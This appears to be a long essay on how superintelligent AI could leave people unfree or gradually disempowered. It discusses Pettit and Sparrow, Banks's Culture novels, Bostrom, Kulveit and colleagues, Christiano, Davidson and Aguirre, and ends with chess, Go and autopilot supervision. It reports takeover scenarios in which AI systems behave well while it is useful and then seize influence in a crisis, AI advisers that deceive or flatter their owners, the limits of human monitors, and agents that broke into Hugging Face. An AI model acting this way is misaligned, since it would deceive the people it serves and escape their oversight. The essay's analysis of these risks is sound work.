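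Pettit illustrates it with a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. The slave may spend every day as he pleases, but only with his master's permission. The master could change his mind tomorrow, or die and leave the slave to a crueller heir. A more familiar theory, *negative liberty*, holds that people are free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they want, so this slave would be free while his master's mood lasts. Pettit thinks that misses what is wrong with slavery. In later work he used Nora, from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, who lives comfortably as long as her husband approves. He indulges her and calls her his skylark and his squirrel.

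Sparrow applies this to AI roughly as follows:

1. People are free only if nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
2. A superintelligence would have that power, because it could defeat human attempts to restrain it.
3. Making it friendly changes what it wants to do but leaves its power intact.
4. People living under a friendly superintelligence would therefore be unfree.
5. If research on AI might really lead to superintelligence, concern for freedom is a strong reason to stop that research.

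The argument holds even if the AI never turns against people. According to Pettit, a state can tax or imprison its citizens without dominating them if they can effectively contest its decisions. A pet cannot contest its owner's decisions, however good they are.

Sparrow also expects domination to affect how people behave. People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow thinks humans would fail this test with a superintelligence and would try to please it, as dogs and cats try to please whoever feeds them. He also thinks people would find it harder to make plans while worrying about how the superintelligence might respond. He thinks many women and employees will recognise this from dealing with someone who has power over them.

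People would still be unfree by Pettit's definition if the AI hid its power. In Tegmark's "protector god" future, the AI lets people feel in control, so they would have no reason to flatter it and would pass the eyeball test even though it still held power over them.

### Consent, laws and an off-switch

If people voted to hand power to a friendly AI, the vote could show that they considered the bargain worthwhile, but it would not make them free under it. Someone who sells himself into slavery is a slave even if he got a good price, and John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law should not enforce such a contract. The vote would also bind the voters' grandchildren, who had no vote. Consent meets Pettit's standard only if people can withdraw it, and then their freedom comes from the power to withdraw it.

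An AI could instead ask people what they wanted before each decision and then do it. Sparrow sees some merit in this, since such an AI would resemble a government's executive more than its legislature. But he argues that a government must also remain "hostage to reason", meaning that citizens can check its power if its reasons fail to convince them, and can overthrow it as a last resort. A superintelligence could stop listening to people, and they would have no way to make it resume.

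Laws have a similar weakness. They restrain officials because courts, voters and, as a last resort, soldiers can act against anyone who breaks them. If an AI could defeat all of these, it would obey the law only as long as it wanted to.

Sparrow makes one exception, for an AI designed to be incapable of ever wanting to act against human interests. He doubts that anyone could limit a superintelligence in this way, or that a machine so limited would be a genuine agent. He also worries that its fixed idea of human interests might be wrong. But he insists that people would still be unfree under an AI that was merely guaranteed never to want to harm them. This is the least convincing part of his argument. Both AIs would treat people well forever because of how their makers designed them, so it is hard to see why the difference should matter so much.

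Thomas Simpson raised a broader objection to Pettit's theory in 2017. If the mere capacity to interfere amounts to domination, he argued, nobody has ever been free, because enough people acting together could overpower any one person. Pettit's defenders reply that people who merely could act together are not yet an agent with power over anyone. A single superintelligence would already be one agent, so Simpson's objection is weaker against Sparrow's argument than against Pettit's theory. Several AI systems that checked one another would be more like ordinary politics, but people would be free only if they could call on those checks themselves.

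An off-switch would give people the power that Sparrow thinks they need, provided they could use it without ruining themselves. When Darrach asked about simply unplugging a computer that got out of hand, Minsky replied that switching off a system that defends a country or runs its economy is like cutting off the country's food supply. He added that the Russians would then have the Americans at their mercy. If one company or president held the switch, everyone else would depend on the holder's goodwill. People who could safely switch the AI off, and who decided together when to do so, would be more like its employers than its pets.

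Sparrow shows that benevolence does not make people free, but he does not show that freedom is worth more than everything a friendly AI could offer. A kind superintelligence might also free people from other masters. Someone who now fears a violent husband or a secret police force might be much less dominated in daily life, even though the AI would have far greater power over everyone. Sparrow accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular. A parent whose child had an incurable disease might consider a cure such a benefit.

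### Good lives among abler minds

The novelist Iain M. Banks described such benefits in detail in his Culture series, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987. The Culture is a civilisation in which highly capable AIs called Minds run the ships and artificial worlds where people live. People live for three or four centuries, can change sex and can leave whenever they want. Nobody has to work, so they fill their time with games, parties, love affairs, art and dangerous sports.

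In *Look to Windward* (2000), a composer asks a Mind whether it could write music as good as his. It says it could, and he asks why he should then bother composing. The Mind replies that climbers still struggle up mountains, even though they may find people at the top who flew there for a picnic.

Sparrow would still call these people pets. The Minds consider it disgraceful to read a person's thoughts without permission, and in *Excession* (1996) they shun a ship that does it. Humans' privacy in the Culture therefore depends on the Minds' restraint. Banks chose to make the Minds kind, so the novels are no evidence that real AI would be. They do make it easier to believe that life under far abler minds could be worth having, and many readers would happily live in the Culture.

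Nick Bostrom considers the same kind of life in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He assumes that alignment and politics have gone well, which sets Sparrow's objection aside, and asks what people would do all day. He distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In *shallow redundancy*, machines do all the jobs, but people still have reasons to exercise, study and bring up their children. In *deep redundancy*, technology removes those reasons too. A pill keeps people fit, a machine puts knowledge into their brains, and a robot is a better parent than they are.

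Bostrom identifies five kinds of value that could survive even deep redundancy.

| Source of value | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonic valence | Pleasure | Waking up happy |
| Experience texture | Experiences whose content is worth having | Being moved by a landscape and understanding how it formed |
| Autotelic activity | Doing something for its own sake | Playing the piano, though a machine plays better |
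| Artificial purpose | Setting a goal that requires one's own effort | Crossing a country on foot |
| Sociocultural entanglement | Purposes that come from other people and traditions | Attending a friend's wedding because she wants you there |

A well-kept dog already enjoys the first, and arguably the third when it chases a ball. People could do better than pets mainly through the other three. Sociocultural entanglement is especially promising because it gives people things to do that no machine can do for them. If your friend wants you at her wedding, a robot can't take your place. However, this depends on people continuing to want one another's company. If they came to prefer the company of AI, fewer occasions would require any particular human.

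### Whether games can replace needed work

Bostrom's artificial purposes are much like games as Bernard Suits described them in *The Grasshopper* (1978). Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could most easily get the ball into the hole by carrying it there, but the rules forbid this, and the golfer accepts the rules because they make golf possible. Suits concluded that games would be the main occupation in a utopia where machines had met every need. Someone who built a house by hand there would be playing a game too, since they could have had a house just by asking for one.

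Suits himself saw a difficulty with this. He imagined a carpenter and a scientist who want their work to be needed and lose heart when they realise they are only playing. The carpenter is as skilled as ever and his house is just as sound, but nobody would have gone without a house if he had not built it.

John Danaher, a philosopher of technology, thinks people can live well without that. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019) he welcomes the end of paid work, which he considers bad for many workers. He is more worried that automation will cut the link between what people do and what happens in the world, leaving them to passively receive benefits from machines. Elsewhere he describes this as becoming more like moral *patients*, whom others may help or harm, and less like moral *agents*, who act and take responsibility. His solution is partly a "utopia of games", in which people develop skills,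 compete and form communities around activities with low stakes outside the game.

Thomas Hurka also defends games, on the grounds that achieving something difficult is good even if the result is trivial, such as getting a ball into a hole. But a difficult achievement has additional value when its result matters. Finding a cure for malaria takes at least as much skill as golf, and it also saves lives. If machines do everything that matters, people could still have the value of achieving difficult things, but they would lose this additional value.

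Studies of unemployed people and lottery winners point in different directions. After the textile mill in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that the unemployed made less and less use of their new free time. Borrowing from the workers' library fell by about half, and men walked more slowly through the village. But the villagers were also very poor, which may explain some of this. Lindqvist and colleagues found in 2020 that large lottery prizes made Swedish winners more satisfied with their lives for more than a decade. Most winners keep working, though, so this result doesn't establish whether money and hobbies would be enough without a job. Neither group lived in a society where everyone had stopped being needed at once and being jobless was no reason for shame.

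Banks's *The Player of Games* (1988) depicts a life of games under more powerful minds. Gurgeh, one of the Culture's best players, is bored because nothing he plays for matters. The Culture wants to send him to a distant empire that chooses its ruler through an enormously complicated game, and he agrees to go only after a drone blackmails him. There he plays as he never has before, because the stakes are real. The reader eventually learns that the drone was working for the Culture, but Gurgeh never does.

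## Passengers: an economy and a state that no longer need people

Unlike zoo animals and pets, which have keepers, passengers usually get into the car willingly. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI, compared people to passengers in a lecture at Harvard. *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, in The Harvard Salient, dates the lecture to 22 October 2026. Ball is the OpenAI employee who found that people in the industry mostly whisper about the end of human primacy.

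In the lecture text published on his blog Hyperdimensional, Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, invest the money and run the factories. The systems outperform even people who use AI, so human involvement only slows the company down, and its owners have a strong reason to hand control to them. If the same thing happens across the economy, and then in government, people become passengers in "a very nice car". They may live better than anyone does today, but they have no control over where they are going, and any work they still do is a kind of play-acting.

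In this scenario, people lose power through decisions to delegate to AI, each of which may be sensible by itself. The AI systems do not rebel, and their owners do not want people to lose power. Ball calls the belief that things will go this way the "silent consensus". Some who hold it look forward to the result, while others dislike it but cannot think of an alternative that would survive superintelligence. Ball says he despises the consensus but admits that it is hard to describe how people would stay in control alongside far more capable machines.

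Ordinary passengers have more influence than this. A taxi passenger chooses the destination even though someone else drives, and the driver takes her there because he wants the fare. Similarly, people now get a great deal from companies and governments because those institutions need their work, taxes and spending. The worry about Ball's car is that AI could leave people with nothing that those institutions need.

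### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument in the most detail. The title is the paper's term for humans losing influence as AI replaces their work and judgement in many small steps, without any AI seizing power. ICML, a major machine-learning conference, published a version as *Position* the same year.

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People deliberately influence these institutions by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and the institutions need people to function. They think the second reason may matter more, though it is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people.

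In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. Someone in a rich city can easily buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, which she has mainly because someone pays for her work.

States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government has a reason to build schools if it wants a productive economy, and to extend political rights if it wants a motivated army. Even a dictator has to staff his security forces with people who may refuse an order. In Petrograd in 1917, many soldiers sent to put down demonstrations joined the protesters, and the tsar abdicated within days.

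Ideas also depend on people to survive. Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as an evolutionary process in which beliefs and practices spread from person to person. A harmful belief can spread widely, but one that destroys the people who hold it tends to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful today.

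### How AI could remove the need

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could eventually do that other work too. They expect even employers who would rather keep people to adopt AI, because their competitors will. Suppose two insurers compete on price, and one lets an AI change its prices every minute while the other has a manager approve each change. If the AI prices well, the second company will keep losing customers until it stops requiring the manager's approval or closes.

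Other pressures also favor replacing workers with AI. Training an accountant takes years, but a company can copy a trained AI for the price of the computing power. Employers have to follow minimum-wage and safety laws and pay social security contributions for human workers, but few such rules apply to AI. If students expect AI to do most legal research soon, fewer will learn to do it, which gives law firms another reason to buy the AI.

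Wages might rise for a while during this process. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. Rising wages would therefore not disprove the argument, which makes it harder to test early on.

As AI companies earn a larger share of national income, the state can collect more tax from them and less from workers. AI can also watch crowds, analyse intelligence and operate weapons, so a government would need fewer police officers and soldiers, who might refuse an order. If AI drafts and interprets the laws, they may become so complicated that citizens cannot use them without an AI's help.

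AI systems already take part in culture by writing stories, making songs and acting as friends and romantic partners. Kulveit and colleagues worry that ideas could start to spread because they suit machines. Their example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. People posted their conversations with Sydney and journalists wrote about it, so later AI models learned about it from their training data. Users could then get other companies' models to imitate it with a few lines of text. Sydney did little harm, and it spread in large part because it fascinated people. But an idea that AI systems passed among themselves could survive even if it was terrible for people.

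### Why one institution may not rescue another

People could try to use the state to protect themselves from the economy, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy can also influence the state. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape laws and public attitudes, and AI companies have the same reason to oppose rules that would limit their sales.

Even a remedy that works may move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state instead of employers, and the state depends on them less than it used to. If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains more power over what they read and hear. Giving citizens more direct control over the state would help with that, but it would also make the state more vulnerable to anyone who can manipulate citizens. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting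 the burden. It is a good reason to assess the remedies together, but it does not show that they do more harm than good. A guaranteed income, for example, might be well worth some extra dependence on the state.

A country could also require companies and ministries to keep people in charge. It would then give up some of the wealth and military strength it could gain from AI, and countries that put AI in charge might overtake it. If they did, the most powerful states could be those where citizens had the least influence.

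### Christiano's slow catastrophe

Christiano made an earlier version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He notes that trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. Reported crime, for example, is easier to measure than actual crime. A police force that wants lower figures can prevent burglaries, but it can also discourage victims from reporting them. AI could try far more strategies than police chiefs can and keep whichever lowered the figures.

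Christiano expects the gap between what is measured and what people really want to widen throughout society. In his scenario, companies make record profits, eventually by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors try to use their wealth to change the world, but their advisers only make them believe they are succeeding. For a time people notice such problems and fix them. Later the system becomes too complicated for human reasoning, and the fixes also rely on AI that pursues measurable goals.

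People may never all agree that something has gone wrong. In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people really do get richer for a while, and intellectuals argue about whether AI systems serve worse purposes than shareholders and corrupt officials did. In his other scenario, "going out with a bang", some AI systems have learned to seek influence. They behave well while that is useful, then stop during a war or some other crisis from which people can no longer recover.

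Christiano's story begins with a failure of alignment. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that people could lose their influence even if each AI system did what its users asked, because the users would be competing with one another.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of the loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be wealthy but have a shrinking share of influence over the economy, culture and state. For instance, if human incomes tripled while the economy grew a hundredfold, people could buy at most 3% of its output. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms, even though their society is rich.

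They compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools and media have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures remain marginal within the states around them. The comparison shows that a culture can flourish without much influence. But it leaves out how those peoples lost their power, which was through war, disease and the seizure of land as well as gradual change.

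Rising prices could turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment. AI may make films, advice and medicines very cheap, but it cannot make much more land. If AI companies can earn more from solar panels on a field than people can pay for the food grown there, food prices will rise. People with only a small share of the world's income and political power would find it hard to outbid the companies or stop them. Kulveit and colleagues compare humans in an extreme version of this scenario to "cattle in an industrial farm", fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

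Relative disempowerment might last indefinitely without becoming absolute, but Kulveit and colleagues would still regard it as an enormous loss of human potential.

### Oil states and the tax example

Some governments already depend relatively little on their citizens' work. Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if it gets much of its income from outside sources, such as oil sales, rather than from taxing its people. According to the theory, citizens who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in government spending, and the government can use its outside income to keep the elite and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI profits to have a similar effect.

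To illustrate how large the change could be, suppose a country produces 100 units of output a year, 60% of which goes to wages, and its government taxes all income at a flat 30%. AI then triples output, but the share going to wages falls to 5%.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 15 |
| Profits and other income | 40 | 285 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 4.5 |
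| Tax from other income | 12 | 85.5 |
| Total tax revenue | 30 | 90 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 5% |

Workers' after-tax pay has fallen from 42 units to 10.5. However, the government can give them half its revenue, or 45 units, which would raise their income to 55.5. If it had paid them nothing previously, they would be about a third richer than before. The government would still have 45 units left, 50% more than its entire previous budget.

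Workers have lost most of their ability to put pressure on the government by withholding taxes or labour. If they all refused to pay tax, the government would lose 5% of its revenue, compared with 60% before. A general strike would once have also stopped the factories, cutting off most of the tax on profits, but AI can now keep them running.

Qatar gives some idea of how this might feel. Its citizens pay no tax on their salaries and receive generous public services. In 2021 they elected most of the country's advisory council for the first time, and in 2024 they voted in a referendum to abolish those elections. Norway also has a lot of oil, but it was a stable democracy long before it found any, and it has remained one.

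Researchers disagree about how much oil harms democracy. In 2001 Michael Ross found that countries that export more oil tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and concluded in 2011 that becoming reliant on oil does not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross later found a harmful effect, but only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil industries. If Norway is a good guide, countries that enter the age of AI with strong elections and courts have a better chance of keeping them.

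The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with most of the argument but doubts that tax is crucial. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he cites Mitt Romney's 2012 remark about the 47% of Americans who paid no federal income tax. Those people could still vote. Mowshowitz thinks ordinary people's influence comes more from their ability to rebel or to stop working. If he is right, the oil comparison is weaker on tax, but the prospect with AI is more worrying. Oil states still need people to police the streets and maintain the wells, even if many of those people are foreigners, so they don't show what happens when a government needs hardly anyone.

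### Whether owners and voters would keep their influence

The economist Tyler Cowen calls the paper one of the smarter arguments he has seen but is far from convinced. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he notes that people were already copying the Chinese AI model DeepSeek for very little money. He expects many people to own AI systems, which would check one another. He adds that any individual is already powerless if the rest of society unites against him, but societies rarely do. He sees no reason to think AIs would either, since even Chinese and American AIs seem unlikely to collude.

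Mowshowitz replies that gradual disempowerment requires only that people compete by giving their AIs more and more independence, because the AIs get better results when nobody interferes. The AIs don't have to collude, disobey or even be misaligned. Cars replaced horses without any conspiracy. This is a good answer to Cowen's point about collusion, but it doesn't address his point about ownership. If AIs earn a fortune for their human owners, the owners should still be able to decide how to spend it.

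Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, develops this objection in rough notes called *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He accepts that people will stop earning wages, but argues that the income will go to the AI's owners, who will be human. If AIs did earn wages, developers could copy them so easily that competition would push those wages down to the cost of running them. And if their wages stayed high, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people.

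Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument from history by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. English aristocrats owned most of the land when the industrial revolution began, but they lost power to factory owners because the new wealth didn't come from land. People who own a large part of today's economy may likewise end up with only a small share of it if it changes very quickly. But many aristocrats stayed rich, and aligned AI could help owners move their money into the right industries.

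Davidson and Mowshowitz agree that owners might leave their AIs entirely unsupervised. Davidson sees this as a way for owners to compete without giving up their property, while Mowshowitz thinks they would control that property only in name. Who is right depends mostly on alignment. An owner keeps her power if she can ask for her money after ten years and get it back, even if she understands nothing the AI did in the meantime, but she loses that power if the AI can talk her out of asking. Her position would then resemble that of small shareholders today, who have little influence over the companies they own.

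Davidson expects most people to lose power, because few people own much capital and governments would have less reason to listen to the rest. He doubts that the last few owners and officials would lose it too. He guesses that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. But it may hardly matter to a passenger without capital whether the driver is an AI or a billionaire.

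Votes are shared much more equally than capital, so they could protect people who own nothing. Societies already look after many people whose labour they do not need, such as pensioners, who have considerable political influence in most democracies. This is probably the best evidence that people can be looked after without being economically useful. But pensioners have children who work, and most workers expect to grow old, so workers have reasons to protect pensioners. Nobody knows how well elections would protect people if almost everyone's labour stopped being needed at once.

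### An AI for every citizen

Davidson also suggests that every person could have an AI that represents their political interests. If a government proposed a 4,000-page housing law, a tenant's AI could read it, explain how it would affect her and argue for changes with millions of other AIs. Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates like these. With such help, citizens might understand and influence the state better than they do now. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to aligned AI.

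Even a good representative needs some way to put pressure on the other side. A lawyer can help a tenant because courts enforce the law against landlords. If the government no longer needed tenants, AIs representing them might argue well and still lose, unless the AIs also had a vote or a veto that officials could not ignore.

People might also choose bad delegates. Davidson tries to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment by imagining about 20 leading AI companies competing for customers. Many customers prefer an AI that flatters them and does not mention that humanity is slowly losing control. These customers adopt ideologies that justify this, and come to think it is fine for AIs to spend resources on worthless projects. People who insist on hearing the truth become a shrinking minority. Davidson found this story more persuasive than he had expected, though he still thinks other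 dangers are more likely.

Davidson is more optimistic about the few people in charge of the leading countries and companies. They would want truthful AI advisers, who would warn them if they were about to lose power, and there are few enough of them to make an agreement. He compares their situation to a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by breaking an agreement but both do better if both keep it than if both break it. Suppose two countries promise to keep humans in command of their armies. Either would gain an advantage by secretly automating, but if the other can find out and retaliate the next year, keeping the promise may be better for both. This works only if automating first does not give a country a permanent lead, because a country with such a lead need not fear retaliation.

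### Nobody was steering before

Cowen questions whether humans were ever in control. No one planned the industrial revolution, and most people who lived through it had almost no influence over its course. If history has always been the result of competition and accident, humans have never had the kind of control that AI could take from them.

Ball raises this objection himself and agrees that no single "we" decides what happens in the world. But he argues that humans collectively are still the main actors on Earth, and that no other species seriously competes with them for control over resources. Similarly, no one decides where the traffic on a busy road goes as a whole, but each car goes where its driver wants, so the traffic reflects people's aims. If the cars chose their own destinations, the traffic might look just as chaotic, but it would no longer reflect those aims.

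Ball's reply is convincing for humanity as a whole, but less so for each individual. A medieval serf had very little power over his own life, and a well-fed passenger with an AI delegate might have more. Ball's argument shows that the species could lose something it now has, but it doesn't establish how many people would notice the loss.

### People would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that scenarios of this kind underestimate how people will react. He complains that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse and treat people as "relatively static onlookers". He thinks people will interpret what is happening to them, blame someone and organise, so he expects serious conflict before or during the spread of AI, possibly between a bloc of people whose jobs depend on the AI industry and a resistance movement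 of people it has harmed. By *social singularity* he means a sudden break in how society works, caused by people expecting superintelligence, whether or not it ever arrives.

He also doubts that disempowerment would happen everywhere at once. The European Union has stricter AI laws and a stronger tradition of protecting workers than the United States, while China's government tightly controls both companies and public debate. These differences could lead to several futures. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition between countries may force the cautious ones to move faster.

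Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, who smashed textile machines in England in the 1810s, and the Swing rioters, farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. The government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites, and the machines stayed in use. The courts transported hundreds of the Swing rioters to Australia, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the same scale afterwards.

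More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier machine-breakers were. But the strike worked because the studios needed scripts and could not yet get good ones without writers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI surveillance could let governments prevent a revolt. If they are right, resistance has its best chance while employers and armies still depend on people.

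This also affects Davidson's suggestion to leave much of the work on gradual disempowerment until the problem has begun to appear. A slow change gives people time to learn what is going wrong, and better AI could help them fix it. But they would also be losing leverage during that time, so waiting makes sense only if their understanding improves faster than their leverage declines.

### Deciding not to build the driver

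Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They also suggest taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more wealth a rule made companies give up, the more they would gain by evading it. Mowshowitz adds that human overseers would have little reason to question an AI's decision if their employer would replace them for causing delays.

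The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to act earlier. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that they should prevent companies from building AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. People have all three, which is why a system with all three could replace them. He wants companies to build "Tool AI" instead, which can be very capable as long as it does not combine all three. For example, a program might predict the shapes of proteins better than any biologist but be unable to run a company.

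His plan has four parts:

1. Companies would measure and report the computing power they use to train and run AI.
2. Governments would set hard caps on that computing power, partly through security features built into AI chips.
3. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, meaning that a victim would not have to prove negligence.
4. Regulation would become stricter as systems became more dangerous, and the most capable would need guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone developed them.

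Mowshowitz's analysis gives this approach some support. He argues that it would take far more coordination to stop every company, ministry and household from relying on advanced AI than to stop its development. Only a few companies make the specialised chips, so Aguirre's caps could be enforced at a small number of places. Aguirre also thinks the companies and countries racing to build such AI are mistaken about what they would gain, because it would absorb power instead of giving it to whoever built it. If they came to believe this, they would have less reason to cheat on the caps.

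The caps would be hard to maintain if developers kept finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. The cheap copies of DeepSeek that reassure Cowen would therefore be a problem for Aguirre's plan. He was also writing in March 2025, before the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face showed how much autonomy companies were already willing to give their systems. Tool AI would not remove all of the pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since a company could replace many of its workers with a collection of narrow tools. But at least some people would still be needed to decide what the tools were for.

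Aguirre does not rule out building more independent AI one day, but he wants humanity to make that choice deliberately, once it knows how to build such AI safely. Some people in the industry now say similar things publicly. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported.

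Ball's remedies also involve not building some kinds of AI, according to The Harvard Salient, a conservative student publication. It reports that he favours agreements and incentives over direct regulation, and would consider restricting knowledge about advanced AI to a trusted few or even nationalising the industry. The Salient objects that this would give a monopoly to the companies that created the danger, including Ball's employer. Its account is hostile, but the objection applies to any plan that keeps AI under human control by limiting who can build it. Most people could still end up as passengers if only a government or a few companies control AI.

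## Chess players, pilots and doctors: people who already watch machines work

Ball's passengers are hypothetical, but some people already work beside machines that do all or part of their job. Computers overtook the best chess and Go players years ago, autopilots fly most of a typical airline flight, and some doctors use software that marks suspicious spots on a screen. These cases help show whether people get worse at a task when a machine takes it over, and whether they also lose their say over it.

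### Chess and the centaurs

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any mixture of people and computers. Three grandmasters, helped by computers and human colleagues, knocked out nearly all the entrants that relied mainly on a machine, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*. The winning team, ZackS, turned out to be two American amateurs with ordinary computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak player who worked well with a computer could beat a strong computer alone, and even a strong player who worked badly with one.

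People called these teams centaurs. The human members steered the game towards openings that suited their program and, if they ran several, chose which to follow. As late as 2014, a team led by the Englishman Anson Williams won a two-month freestyle event with 30 entrants, as Nickel (2014) reported in *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*. Many writers on work took centaurs as a sign that people would stay useful alongside machines that outperformed them.

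Chess programs kept improving, and the human contribution seems to have shrunk to almost nothing. The best evidence comes from correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult any program. A commenter in *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, counted 126 draws and no wins in the world championship that began in 2022. In another top event, the commenter counted 136 draws and one win, which came after the loser chose a move outside the program's top five suggestions. The commenter is anonymous, and the count doesn't compare human-program teams with programs playing alone. But if human judgement still added much, the players with the best judgement should win occasionally.

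Human chess has not suffered from the rise of stronger programs. The New Atlantis described how, in November 2018, fans followed Magnus Carlsen's defence of his title in London while much stronger programs played one another in an online championship. Professionals use computers to prepare, but the rules forbid using them during a game. People no longer find the best moves, but they still decide who may enter, how long a game lasts and what counts as cheating.

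This arrangement is stable because spectators want to see people play. Few customers care whether a person set the price of their insurance, so most workers couldn't count on similar demand to protect them from the pressure to delegate that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Go players got better

Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, in March 2016. Lee retired in 2019 and said that AI was an entity that could not be defeated. Other professionals kept competing, and their play improved.

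*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the study used KataGo, a program stronger than any human, to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the best move KataGo could find. The smaller the difference, the better the decision. By this measure, the quality of play changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply.

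Players also became more original. Shin and colleagues looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in their records had played before. After AlphaGo, this move tended to come earlier. Before AlphaGo, new moves scored about 0.61 points lower than familiar ones on the researchers' index of quality. Familiar moves then improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, which reduced the gap to 0.09.

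Players seem to have learned something general about Go rather than simply memorising the computer's moves. When the researchers looked only at the 60% or so of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice, they found a similar improvement. Decisions also improved between moves 21 and 50, by which point nearly every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before. An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), suggests that players benefited from seeing how a program reasoned.

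Shin and colleagues had no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, so they cannot rule out other causes, but the timing makes a coincidence unlikely. Go is a counterexample to the idea that people inevitably decline once a machine surpasses them. But the players had a strong reason to learn from the program, because they still had to play without it.

Even a program far stronger than any human can have a weakness that a human can exploit. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against the Go program KataGo by slowly encircling its stones in a way it failed to detect. He played without a computer's help, but researchers had used another program to find the weakness, which suggests that people may need machines to discover where machines go wrong.

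### Why it is hard to watch an autopilot

Airline passengers care about arriving safely, and few mind whether a person or a computer is flying. Pilots have therefore handed over much of the work, and for long stretches their main job is to watch. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why watching is harder than it sounds (Bainbridge, 1983). Most of its examples come from industrial plants, where operators supervised automatic controls, but it also draws on flying.

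Designers often automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable. They then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which usually include taking over when something goes wrong. An emergency demands more skill than normal operation, but automation has left the operator with less practice. Bainbridge noted that the first people to supervise automated plants still relied on skills they had learned by running the plants by hand, which their successors would never have learned.

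Watching is difficult in itself. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but someone still has to notice when one breaks.

Bainbridge's most serious irony applies to superintelligence. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, then asks a person to check them. If the computer works faster and considers more factors, that person can judge only whether the results look acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. More training would help with emergencies, and she thought the most reliable systems might need the most training because their operators get so little practice. But more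 training would not enable anyone to check decisions beyond human judgement. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend her criticism to the usual remedies, including training and written procedures, which they think can also make a problem worse.

### Which flying skills fade

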